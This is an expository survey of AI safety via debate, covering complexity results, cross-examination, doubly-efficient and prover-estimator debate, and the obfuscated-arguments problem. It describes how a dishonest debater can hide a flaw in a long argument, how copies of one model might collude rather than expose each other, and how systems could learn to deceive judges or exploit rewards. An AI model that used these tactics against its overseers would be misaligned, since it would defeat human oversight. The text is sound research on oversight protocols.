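Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might choose wrongly if the debate stopped after the second or third statement, so it continues until one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind.

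A full comparison of the two places would cover beaches, prices, weather and much else, but the debate follows a single line of argument because each debater picks the point it considers most damaging to the other. A debater that abandons its answer loses. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, training both systems to win should make them honest, and the developer can then use their answers without holding a debate each time.

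Debate makes it easier to test whether an answer is the best one. Researchers needed fourteen months to prove that Helsgaun's route through Sweden was the shortest. In a debate, Alice proposes a route, and Bob only has to show a shorter one to refute her. The judge checks by adding up the distances. If Bob shows no shorter route, the judge accepts Alice's. Bob's failure is good evidence that Alice's route is the shortest only if he would have found a shorter one had it existed.

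### Why debate reaches PSPACE

Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect players and a judge that runs in polynomial time, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. The proof treats a logical formula as a game. Take this one, where ∃ means "there is a value" and ∀ means "for every value":

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

Alice claims that the formula is true, and Bob claims that it is false. They set the variables from left to right, with Alice choosing values for those marked ∃ and Bob for those marked ∀. The judge then checks the three conditions. If Alice makes x true and later gives z the opposite value to Bob's y, she meets all three conditions whichever value he chooses, so the formula is true.

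If z came before y, Alice would have to choose z without knowing Bob's choice. Bob could then copy her value, and one of the last two conditions would fail. The reordered formula is therefore false, so Bob can always win.

The general proof works backwards from the last variable. Once every variable has a value, the judge can see who has won. If Alice chooses the last variable, she can win exactly when at least one of its values meets the conditions, which is what ∃ means. If Bob chooses it, Alice can win exactly when both values do, which is what ∀ means. Repeating this for each earlier variable shows that Alice can force a win if the formula is true and Bob can if it is false. A standard theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE can be translated into such a formula of polynomial length, so the judge's work stays manageable.

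The translation uses the same halving as refereed delegation. A program with 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so it either stops within that many steps or runs forever. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through, which corresponds to "there is a middle state". Bob picks the half he disputes, which corresponds to "for every half". After 1,000 rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check.

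Debate can't go beyond PSPACE in this form, for the same reason that a single prover can't.

The proof also works with any oracle. In the sum-check protocol, the verifier ended at a random point that didn't correspond to a real passage. In the formula game, every variable is true or false, so the judge ends with a real passage and can show it to the lawyer. Nothing else in the proof depends on how the judge checks the final conditions.

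Two debaters can establish whether an oracle gives an odd number of "yes" answers to a million questions, which a single prover could not do. Alice might claim that there are 431,207 "yes" answers, with 215,000 in the first half of the questions and 216,207 in the second. The judge checks the addition, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. If the total is false, at least one half must be false too. After 20 rounds of halving, Alice is making a claim about one question, and the judge checks it by asking the oracle. However, the debaters have to know the answers to all the questions.

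### Cross-examination

A dishonest debater can exploit an ambiguous word by waiting for the objection and then choosing whichever meaning avoids it. A team at OpenAI studied tricks like this in late 2019, while looking for ways for non-experts to get correct answers from experts. One remedy is cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a separate copy of the debater that hasn't seen the objection. With a language model, this only requires running the model again without the later messages. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), credit a conversation with Chelsea Voss for inspiring the idea.

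The earlier rota problem shows how much this helps. Five people stand in a ring, and each has quarrelled with both neighbours. No rota with two shifts can keep every quarrelling pair apart, but Alice claims to have one. Bob names a quarrelling pair, and the judge asks Alice for their shifts. If she hears both names, she can say "one early, one late", whichever pair Bob chose. The judge should therefore ask one copy of Alice about the first person and another copy about the second. A copy that knows only one name can't adapt its answer to the pair. If the copies always give the same answer to the same question, their answers form a fixed rota. Some quarrelling pair must then be on the same shift, and Bob can find it by questioning more copies.

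With five people, Alice could write out the rota. The copies become necessary when the list of people is exponentially long and a short rule determines who has quarrelled with whom. With three shifts instead of two, this problem is as hard as any in NEXP. The rota is far too long for anyone to read, but the judge needs only two entries from it. If a valid rota exists, Alice can answer from it and win against any accusation. If none exists, every fixed set of answers puts two people who have quarrelled on the same shift. Debate with cross-examination can therefore settle every problem in NEXP.

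Unlike the method with two cooperating provers, cross-examination works with any oracle, because the judge only checks a real entry or asks a real question. But it requires a stronger assumption, that the two provers compete.

The copies also have to be consistent and independent. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two honest copies may disagree about an unclear case. If the copies share a memory or can recognise which objection prompted the question, a dishonest debater can adapt again.

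Even a smaller commitment can make lying harder. In an image experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued about which digit an image showed by revealing six pixels to a classifier. The honest program won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its digit in advance and 74.4% when it didn't.

### Debate with feasible work for both sides

The 2018 theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. An honest debater might need exponential computation to defend a true answer, which no real model could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore requires that the honest side can win with polynomial computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

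Their simplest protocol applies to a known procedure of *T* steps, some of which ask a person for a judgement:

1. Alice writes out every step and its result.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier results on which it depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step. If it requires a human judgement, the judge asks for it.

For the contract, Alice writes down the verdict she says the lawyer would give on each of the 10,000 passages. Bob challenges one entry, say the one for passage 6,203. The lawyer reads that passage, and Alice wins if the lawyer agrees with her entry. If all her entries are right, no challenge can succeed. If one is wrong, an honest Bob can find it by repeating the procedure himself. Because Bob points the lawyer to the bad passage, the contract doesn't have to be robust, unlike in the single-prover protocols, where the lawyer had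 to come across the passage by chance.

The table lists the resources required, leaving out constant factors. *S* is the memory the procedure needs, *l* is the length of a question to the person, and *K* measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in the person's answers.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | constant |
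| Cross-examination, fixed answers | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | constant |
| Cross-examination, random answers | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

In the first protocol, the judge has to read whole memory states, which could be as long as the contract. Cross-examination removes this cost.

The debaters also need the lawyer's answers, but in practice they would predict them from what they learned in training, so only the judge's questions go to a real person. After training, the developer can run the debate without a person and trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

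### When people's answers vary

Irving and colleagues saw that the halving protocol fails when its steps involve chance, for example when a lawyer's answers vary. A dishonest Alice can pick outcomes that are each plausible but extremely unlikely together, such as heads on every one of a thousand coin tosses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by making both debaters supply the randomness. At each step where a person would answer yes or no:

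1. Alice states the probability of a yes, say 0.75.
2. Copies of Alice and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, say 0.7 and 0.6.
3. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, which leaves 0.3. This is below 0.75, so the answer is yes.
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks the stated probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to people many times and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's number.
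5. If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts the final result.

If either number is truly random, so is the result, and neither debater can choose the outcome alone.

In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice reviews the published studies and leaves one out, saying that people would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them see the flaw.

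Alice could still shift every probability in her favour by too little for the judge to notice. The protocol therefore requires the procedure to be *K*-Lipschitz, which means that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by at most *K* times δ. A procedure that picks one of 10,000 chatbot replies at random and reports whether a person finds it polite has a *K* of about 1. A procedure that approves a contract only if all 10,000 passages pass can be far more sensitive. If each passage's probability of passing falls from 1 to 0.9999, the contract's probability of approval falls from 1 to about 0.37. Here *K* is about 10,000, but the protocol saves human judgements only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps, which in this case is 100.

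Repeating each question can reduce *K*. Suppose the lawyer approves each good passage at least 90% of the time and each bad one at most 10% of the time. If the procedure uses the majority of 200 answers about each passage, small shifts in these rates hardly affect the result, and *K* is at most 5. The debaters predict these answers, so the lawyer doesn't have to give all two million.

A constant can still be very large, though. The published protocol requires 192*d*² log 100 human answers to the disputed question, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. For *K* = 1, that is about 20 million answers, partly because the judge has to estimate a probability to within 1/600. A more careful analysis might reduce the number considerably, but as it stands, the theorem shows how the required work grows without providing a practical procedure.

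Whether the answers are fixed or variable, someone has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, even though a person will check only one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let Alice propose the plan, provided that she writes out a justification that people could verify with enough time. But a model may reach a correct answer through a pattern it learned from millions of examples and have no such justification to give, in which case the protocol can't help it defend the answer.

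The debaters also need to predict human judgements very accurately. If Alice predicts correctly for 99% of the 10,000 passages, she has made about 100 mistakes, and Bob can win by pointing to any of them, even if the contract is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximately correct predictions could be enough.

### Deciding a million-gate circuit from 23 bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how little of a debate the judge has to read. It defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict when the honest debater plays well.

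Suppose a circuit has 2²⁰ gates, each with two inputs, and Alice claims that its output is 0. She writes down the value of every gate. Bob writes the number of a gate that he says is wrong, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads this number and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, 23 bits in total. If it is an AND gate and Alice recorded inputs of 1 and 0 with an output of 1, she loses. If she recorded a 1 at the output gate, contradicting her own claim, Bob can point there instead.

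In general, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a circuit with *s* gates. If a problem has a million input bits and every one of them can matter, the judge must read at least 20 bits. A judge that reads only 19, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) different places across all possible debates, and it must be able to reach a million. Letting the judge choose places at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

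The 2026 paper's main theorem covers every problem that debate can settle with a polynomial-time judge. Alice and Bob hold the original debate, and then Alice writes out the judge's computation. Bob points to one step, and a new judge checks only that step. The number of bits the new judge reads, or queries, grows in proportion to log *n* for an input of *n* bits. The paper's estimate of around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, is too optimistic as a general statement, because the proof would give a bound of 63 if the original judge's circuit had *n*³ gates.

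None of these numbers measures human time. The theorem assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't show whether a real model could find the faulty gate. Alice's transcript is as long as the circuit, and someone has to produce and store it. A program can read Bob's 20-bit number instantly, so the human only has to judge the disputed step. That is trivial for a gate with two inputs, but could take a lawyer a day if the step is "this clause is enforceable". Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and questions of human value among their open problems, and ask whether real language models would show the same savings.

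### Do the debaters really oppose each other?

All these results assume that one side gains from exposing the other. A company using data centres can choose rivals with separate owners, but in AI debate, both sides may be copies of the same model and might learn not to expose each other. Rewarding the winner encourages them to compete during training, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained systems will do so.

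Irving and colleagues reply that a debater can always win by exposing a bargain with its opponent. They also reject rewarding both sides when both seem honest, because the two could then agree on the same lie. But they know of no theory showing that training will settle on honest play. Two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and one of them could then start lying successfully. Training against older versions of the opponent may prevent this but isn't guaranteed to.

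The reply shows why honest debate would be stable if training reached it, but the developer still needs evidence that it did. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats that evidence as a separate requirement. It combines debate with good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that the models explore enough strategies in training. It also relies on continued training during use, and claims sufficient safety only where a single mistake does little harm.

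### Is the judge right about the last step?

People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If the judge would decide the last step of a debate by prejudice, a skilled liar can steer the debate to that step. A critic may also worry that training a system to convince people trains it to deceive them.

Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, selecting and training them, and identifying the kinds of question they can't judge reliably. They also point out that ordinary reinforcement learning agents can already learn to exploit their reward functions, so the danger isn't unique to debate. Debate at least adds an opponent who gains from exposing the trick. Lawyers who all overlook the same trap would miss it again in a spot check, but in a debate, Bob can explain how the clause would let the supplier triple its price. This advantage disappears in protocols where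 the judge sees only the disputed passage.

The judge may not even understand the subject. In one example from Irving and colleagues, Alice claims that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake in a proof of several thousand pages. Bob defends the lemma with earlier results, and the debate narrows until the judge has to check one small inference containing unfamiliar words. Alice can't keep moving her objection, because she has committed to where the first mistake is. This works if people can reliably follow the form of an argument without understanding its terms, an assumption that Irving and colleagues expect to make readers uneasy. Finding out how often it works requires experiments with human and model judges.

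If people make the same mistake even after hearing both sides, debate will reproduce it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can handle human answers that vary at random, but leave open what happens when those answers are wrong for some of the questions.

### Are the debaters equally able?

A much stronger liar could make claims that its honest opponent can't refute. Irving and colleagues would use the same model for both sides, which makes them equal in general ability. One side may still benefit from speaking first or last, but the developer can measure this advantage and correct for it, for example by holding each debate twice and reversing the order the second time. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers its network computes, so that intentional lies are easy to discover.

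Exposing a false argument can be harder than making one, even when the two systems are equally capable. Bob may know from Alice's activations that she is lying, but he still has to show the judge a particular step that is wrong. Alice may have built an argument so long that neither of them can find that step.

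## What if a false argument hides its flaw from both debaters?

Suppose Alice claims in a debate with Bob that a certain 617-digit number is prime. Both can run a fast test that shows it is composite, so both know she is wrong, but the test doesn't produce a factor. Alice argues that the number has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob has to choose which half to dispute.

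A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so the range can end there. If the number is the product of two different primes, exactly one of them lies in the range, and exactly one of Alice's two claims is false. For 8,051, she would have to claim that no factor lies between 2 and 45 and none between 46 and 89, and Bob would quickly find 83. For the 617-digit number, Bob can only guess which half contains the factor. If he could always tell, he could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times, and nobody knows a feasible way to factor such numbers. If he guesses wrong even once, Alice spends the rest of the debate defending a true claim. His chance of guessing right every time is less than one in 10³⁰⁰.

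Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the argument has a flaw, but neither can find it with feasible effort.

### Debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano came across the problem while testing debates about physics questions, with people in every role. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they couldn't just work out the answers themselves. Cross-examination and other new rules stopped dishonest debaters from being evasive or ambiguous, but they could still build a long argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied, and they found no way to locate the flaw except by looking at every claim. They support this with worked examples,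 not win rates, so it is hard to tell how often such an argument would beat a well-prepared opponent.

They also give a method for constructing such arguments. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that a bridge is safe. She picks a statement with about a 50% chance of being true, such as "the steel came from the northern mill". She then makes two claims: that the steel came from that mill, and that if it did, the bridge is safe. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false, so exactly one of her two claims is false. With a small change, the same method lets her defend each of these claims with two more. After 20 rounds, she has about a million claims, only one of which is false. In a real debate, she would choose statements that look relevant to the bridge.

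### Why the judge can't just reject these arguments

If a judge rejected every long argument that the opponent insisted was flawed somewhere, a dishonest Bob could defeat an honest argument by insisting the same thing. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees one debater who says it is probably sound and another who says it probably isn't. Checking a step would rarely help the judge tell which kind it is, because every step in the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

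Barnes and Christiano don't expect the prime number example to cause real trouble, because the honest debater could explain why a mistake in the proof of the fast test would be much easier to find than a factor. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. When they wrote out less than half of the tree for an honest argument, it already had around 30 claims. At the end of a branch, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

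An honest debater may also have to give an argument that differs from the way it found the answer. A physicist may see the answer quickly because of years of experience, but a layperson needs a chain of simple steps. That experience may not help the physicist find an error in the chain.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out the whole argument, so that Bob can check every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this can be infeasible because, even if the AI system's own computation is short, the version a person could judge may be far too long to write out. Debaters therefore need to explore a small part of a long argument without writing it all down, which lets Alice hide a flaw.

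The earlier results that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE or NEXP assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so this problem greatly weakens them. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with its own resources. They would trust a larger argument only if a random search would probably expose a wrong one, either because the argument is short enough or because it stays correct unless it has many flaws.

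### Letting Bob be unsure

In the halving protocol, Bob had to name the false claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) lets him give probabilities instead. Alice, the prover, breaks the problem into sub-claims and chooses where the debate goes next. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each sub-claim is to be true.

The debate works as follows:

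1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A program draws a random answer with that probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches hers.
2. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim. These may depend on which of the earlier sub-claims are true.
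4. The program uses Bob's probabilities to draw "true" or "false" for each sub-claim, and works out what this implies for the current claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. After the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining sub-claim is true. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict, and whether she predicted the direction correctly.

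Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. The amount at stake grows by a factor ρ each time. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the stakes are:

| Stage | Largest possible reward |
|---|---|
| Bob's first estimate | 1/256 |
| Round 1 | 1/64 |
| Round 2 | 1/16 |
| Round 3 | 1/4 |
| The judge's decision | 1 |

### Why an obfuscated argument earns nothing

Suppose Alice divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of them does, but neither debater has any idea which. Bob says that exactly one interval contains the factor and that each has a 10% chance of containing it.

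Alice now has to pick an interval and bet on it. She might bet that Bob's 90% for "no factor here" is too low. Ignoring the stake for that round, she gains 0.1 if the interval has no factor, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it has one. Her average gain is zero, and it is also zero if she bets the other way. In the old protocol, Bob's ignorance would have let her win almost every time.

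Bob also has to be consistent with his earlier statement that the number is composite, which is why his probabilities may depend on each other. He gives the first interval a 1/10 chance of containing the factor. If it doesn't, he gives the second a 1/9 chance, and so on. If the first nine are all empty, he gives the tenth a probability of 1. Each of the program's draws then contains exactly one factor. If he had treated the intervals as independent, with a 1/10 chance each, about 35% of the draws would have contained no factor, and Alice could have won by predicting the inconsistency.

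Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare debating an argument whose flaw neither side can find to reviewing a program written as one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but perhaps neither its author nor the reviewer knows where they are. The reviewer can still call each part doubtful, and the author can't show that any of these doubts is unreasonable.

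The proof extends this to every strategy Alice might use. It shows that Bob can choose probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth, meaning that her bets gain almost nothing on average over many questions. To construct these probabilities, the proof first treats every combination of answers as equally likely. If one of Alice's possible bets makes a profit on average, the proof adjusts the probabilities to reduce that profit. After a limited number of these adjustments, no profitable bet remains.

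Nobody can carry out this procedure for a hard question, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and doesn't need much more computation than Alice, at least when each claim has only a few sub-claims, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find him.

Bob also has to know what Alice knows. If she made the 617-digit number by multiplying two primes, she knows which interval contains the factor and can win by betting on any other interval. Irving accepts this limit in the discussion below the 2025 post. He thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar model that can see her thoughts or context, but that the argument fails if she is a very different or stronger model.

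### Why honesty pays if the argument is stable

The protocol also has to reward Alice for giving true answers, even if Bob pretends to doubt them. This depends on stability. An argument step is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the sub-claims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ times ε.

Suppose ρ = 4, there are three rounds, and Alice gives a true answer. Bob dishonestly says it has only a 50% chance of being right. In round 1, Alice bets that his estimate is too low. The stake is 1/64, so she gains 0.5/64 = 1/128 if Bob's probabilities for the sub-claims now imply the true answer.

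Bob can avoid this loss by choosing probabilities that also imply 50%. But because the step is 4-stable, at least one of those probabilities must be wrong by at least 0.5/4, or 12.5 percentage points. Alice picks that sub-claim. The error is now a quarter as large, but the stake is four times as large, so she again stands to gain 1/128. Bob can keep postponing the loss until the judge decides the last sub-claim, but he can't make it smaller. His original lie lowered Alice's expected payoff by only 0.5/256 = 1/512, so he would have done better by being honest.

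If the step weren't stable, Bob could get away with denying a true conclusion. Suppose the conclusion requires all of 1,000 sub-claims to be true. By saying that exactly one of them is false and that he doesn't know which, Bob can deny the conclusion completely while being wrong by only 0.1 percentage points on each sub-claim. Alice knows that they are all true but can gain very little from this. The same strategy protects an honest Bob from an obfuscated argument.

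### The mistake in the first version

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, left some of Bob's options out of its definition of stability. The definition covered only errors that stay small no matter how the earlier sub-claims turn out. The July 2026 revision uses the overall probability that Bob gives each sub-claim.

An example with three truthful witnesses shows the difference. The conclusion holds if at least two of them are telling the truth. If Bob gives each witness a 10% chance of lying, independently of the others, the conclusion fails with probability 2.8%. This is well below the 10% for each witness, so the argument looks very stable.

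But Bob can instead claim a 15% chance that exactly two witnesses are lying, with each pair equally likely. Each witness belongs to two of the three pairs, so each still has a 10% chance of lying. The conclusion now fails with probability 15%. Under the first definition, this didn't count as a small error, because once the first witness turns out to be lying, Bob's probabilities for the other two are far from the truth. Yet Alice rarely gets a chance to exploit this, since the first witness is usually truthful.

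The correct value of ρ here is therefore 15/10 = 1.5. The original theorem required errors to shrink by half at each level, which is impossible under the corrected definition. If any set of false sub-claims could overturn a conclusion, Bob can say that they are all false together, and the conclusion's error is then at least as large as theirs. The best possible value of ρ is 1, and errors usually grow from level to level.

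### What the corrected theorem guarantees

Let *d* be the number of rounds, *q* the number of sub-claims in each round and *n* the length of the question. The corrected proof gives two bounds:

- Completeness: suppose that on all but a fraction γ of questions, Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly, and that on all but a fraction γ, every step is ρ-stable. She then has a strategy with an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
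- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's and every η greater than zero, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below *c*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *c* is the fraction of questions she answers correctly. His strategy needs a circuit whose size grows in proportion to *q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η², and which may consult Alice's strategy at each gate.

Soundness doesn't depend on stability, because an honest Bob can defeat a false argument even if it is unstable and full of sub-claims that nobody can settle. If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true answer, she may lose the debate, but the judge isn't misled into accepting a false answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a requirement for usefulness rather than safety.

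With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the margin 1/ρ^(*d*+1) is 1/256. An Alice that always answers correctly can earn at least this much on average, while one that never answers correctly earns at most η. Bob has to make η much smaller than 1/256 for the difference to be clear, and his work grows with 1/η². The number of sub-claims, *q*, matters even more. The factor 2^(3*q*) is 512 for *q* = 3 but has 90 digits for *q* = 99, so the bound is useful only when Alice splits each claim into a few sub-claims.

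The result also requires a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply. If her questions come from a fixed distribution and the conditions hold on nearly all of them, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of them correctly in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, where ε sets how exact the approximation is. To imitate this order of play in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. They report no experiments, so their work doesn't show whether real models would reach the equilibrium.

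### Letting Bob choose at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob no longer has to estimate anything. At each level:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. A rule that both sides accepted beforehand must lead from these answers to her claim.
2. Bob works out how sensitive the conclusion is to false answers. If its sensitivity is greater than ρ, Alice loses immediately.
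3. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the rule and her answers, and the debate continues with it.

After *d* levels, the judge checks one sub-claim, and Alice wins if her answer was right.

Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 papers on the subject support it. She says that 66 of them support it and are correct. If she is wrong and most don't, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims about individual papers are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing any statistics, and have at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a false one.

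When there are many papers, we can calculate with fractions. Alice claims that two thirds of the papers support her. If most papers actually oppose her, she must have misreported at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers as supporters. Bob picks from the two thirds, so his chance of finding a false answer is (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. The sensitivity ρ is one divided by this chance, or 4.

If Alice can choose which answers are false, Bob can't do better than this, because she could spread her false answers evenly at random over the two thirds. The answer for any paper he picks then has only a 1/4 chance of being false. A "block" is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if they were all reversed, such as the answers for 17 of the 66 papers. For any rule, ρ is one divided by the best chance Bob can guarantee of picking a false answer, whichever block Alice has misreported. Complexity theorists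 call ρ fractional block sensitivity, and it is the same ρ as in the corrected definition of stability. Chen and colleagues' ε-robustness is a special case, with ρ at most 1/ε.

The next table applies this to several kinds of argument. The last column shows ρ³, the greatest number of three-level debates that Bob needs on average to catch a lie if every level has the same form.

| Alice's argument | Fewest false answers that overturn it | ρ | ρ³ |
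|---|---|---|---|
| One factor shows that a number is composite | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 99 papers agree, and a majority is enough | 50 of 99 | 1.98 | 8 |
| 66 of 99 papers agree, and a majority is enough | 17 of 66 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, and a majority is enough | 1 of 50 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 steps have to be correct | 1 of 99 | 99 | 970,299 |

With a limit of ρ = 4, Bob would reject the last two arguments immediately, even if they were correct.

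A false claim that stays within the limit has at least a 1/4 chance of leading to another false claim at the next level. After three levels, the chance that the judge is given a false answer to check is therefore at least 1/ρ^*d* = 1/64. If Bob repeats the debate 293 times with fresh randomness, he has a 99% chance of catching a lie. The judge then decides at most 293 sub-claims, out of *q*^*d* = 99³ = 970,299 at the bottom of the complete tree.

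These numbers hold only if honest Alice always agrees with the judge. If a human judge disagrees with her 1% of the time, the chance that they agree in all 293 debates is about 5%. The verifier could allow some disagreements, but it would then have to distinguish a 1% failure rate from one of about 2.5%. By a rough calculation, doing so with 99% reliability in each direction takes around 1,500 debates.

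### How the two protocols compare

| | Prover-estimator debate | Protocol of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next sub-claim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| What the guarantee covers | the average over many questions | each individual question |
| Type of equilibrium | Stackelberg | dominant strategies |
| Smallest advantage of honesty | 1/ρ^(*d*+1) in expected reward | 1/ρ^*d* in the chance of winning |

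An average guarantee may be enough for training, where a few wrong rewards among thousands do little harm. It is less reassuring to someone deciding whether a particular bridge is safe, because a model that answers 99.9% of questions correctly could still be wrong about that bridge. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob has the same minimum chance of exposing a false answer to any question, including one that Alice chose because it is hard.

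In Li and colleagues' protocol, each side has a dominant strategy, which is one that works best whatever the other side does. Alice can guarantee a win by answering truthfully with a suitable argument, and Bob can't do better than to follow his sampling rule. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best probabilities depend on Alice's strategy, so he may have to relearn them whenever she changes it. Li and colleagues therefore expect an equilibrium in dominant strategies to be easier to reach in training. This seems plausible, but they have no experiments either.

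Random choice may also help when the judge is biased. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the 2025 post, pointed out that Alice both writes the sub-claims and picks which one the judge sees, so she could lead the debate to a question that people tend to get wrong. In Li and colleagues' protocol, she can still write misleading sub-claims, but she can't make sure Bob picks them.

To find the right probabilities, Bob has to solve a linear program with one condition for each set of answers that could overturn the conclusion. With *q* sub-claims, there could be up to 2^*q* of these sets. For a majority vote, he can instead choose each claimed supporter with equal probability. The rule needs to be simple because a complicated one could make this step take a lot of computation.

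### Could a better protocol do without stability?

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under their assumptions. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker that can read Alice's whole argument and question her as much as it likes, but must ask the oracle to learn whether a sub-claim at the bottom is true. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the checker asks the oracle *m* questions, its probability of accepting differs by at most *m*/ρ^*d* between a world where the argument is sound and some world where it isn't.

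For ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, a checker must ask at least 63 questions (0.98 × 64, rounded up) to be right at least 99% of the time. The proof uses the same idea as Chang and colleagues' limit on single provers. Reversing a set of answers that the checker is unlikely to ask about makes the argument false, and the checker usually doesn't detect the change. The proof assumes that all the questions at the bottom of the tree are different.

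The bound counts questions from Bob as well as from the judge. In doubly-efficient debate, a person needs to answer only one question, but Bob first has to go through all 970,299 sub-claims to find the false one. Li and colleagues' result means Bob can't avoid a long search unless the argument is stable or he has another way to find the flaw.

The checker may well have some idea where to look for the flaw, but the theorem treats human judgement as a black box that the checker can learn about only by asking questions. An experienced lawyer reading a contract looks hardest at the clauses that are most likely to contain traps, and a model trained on many contracts could learn the same patterns. The lower bound doesn't rule out a protocol that uses such knowledge, but nobody has yet proved a guarantee for one.

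Earlier researchers got past similar limits for ordinary computations by dropping the black-box assumption and rewriting the computation as polynomials. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, because it would require something like reading the code that produces the judgement. They leave open whether relaxing the black-box assumption in another way could lead to better protocols.

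### Which real arguments are stable?

Arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence are the most promising. If 90 of 100 good studies find that a drug works, a few mistakes won't change the conclusion. Researchers who combine studies already check this by leaving out one study at a time and seeing whether the result changes. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software example, Alice supports her code with enough tests that it is likely to work even if Bob doubts any single test.

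A long deduction is the hard case because one wrong step can ruin it. Splitting it into smaller groups of steps doesn't help. If a deduction with about a million steps is split in two at each of 20 levels, ρ is only 2, but ρ^*d* is 2²⁰, still about a million. The argument about the 617-digit number has this form. Each time Alice halves the range, ρ is 2, and Bob's chance of finding the factor halves.

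In their 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving suggested making arguments stable by supporting each basic claim with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. This worked under the original definition, though they warned that someone must check that the evidence is independent. Under the corrected definition, voting doesn't make a long deduction stable. Suppose ten steps all have to be correct, and three witnesses vote on each. Two false witnesses can overturn any step, and ρ is 10 × 1.5 = 15, which is worse than the 10 for the steps alone. Several separate arguments for the final conclusion would help much more than extra support for each step of a single argument.

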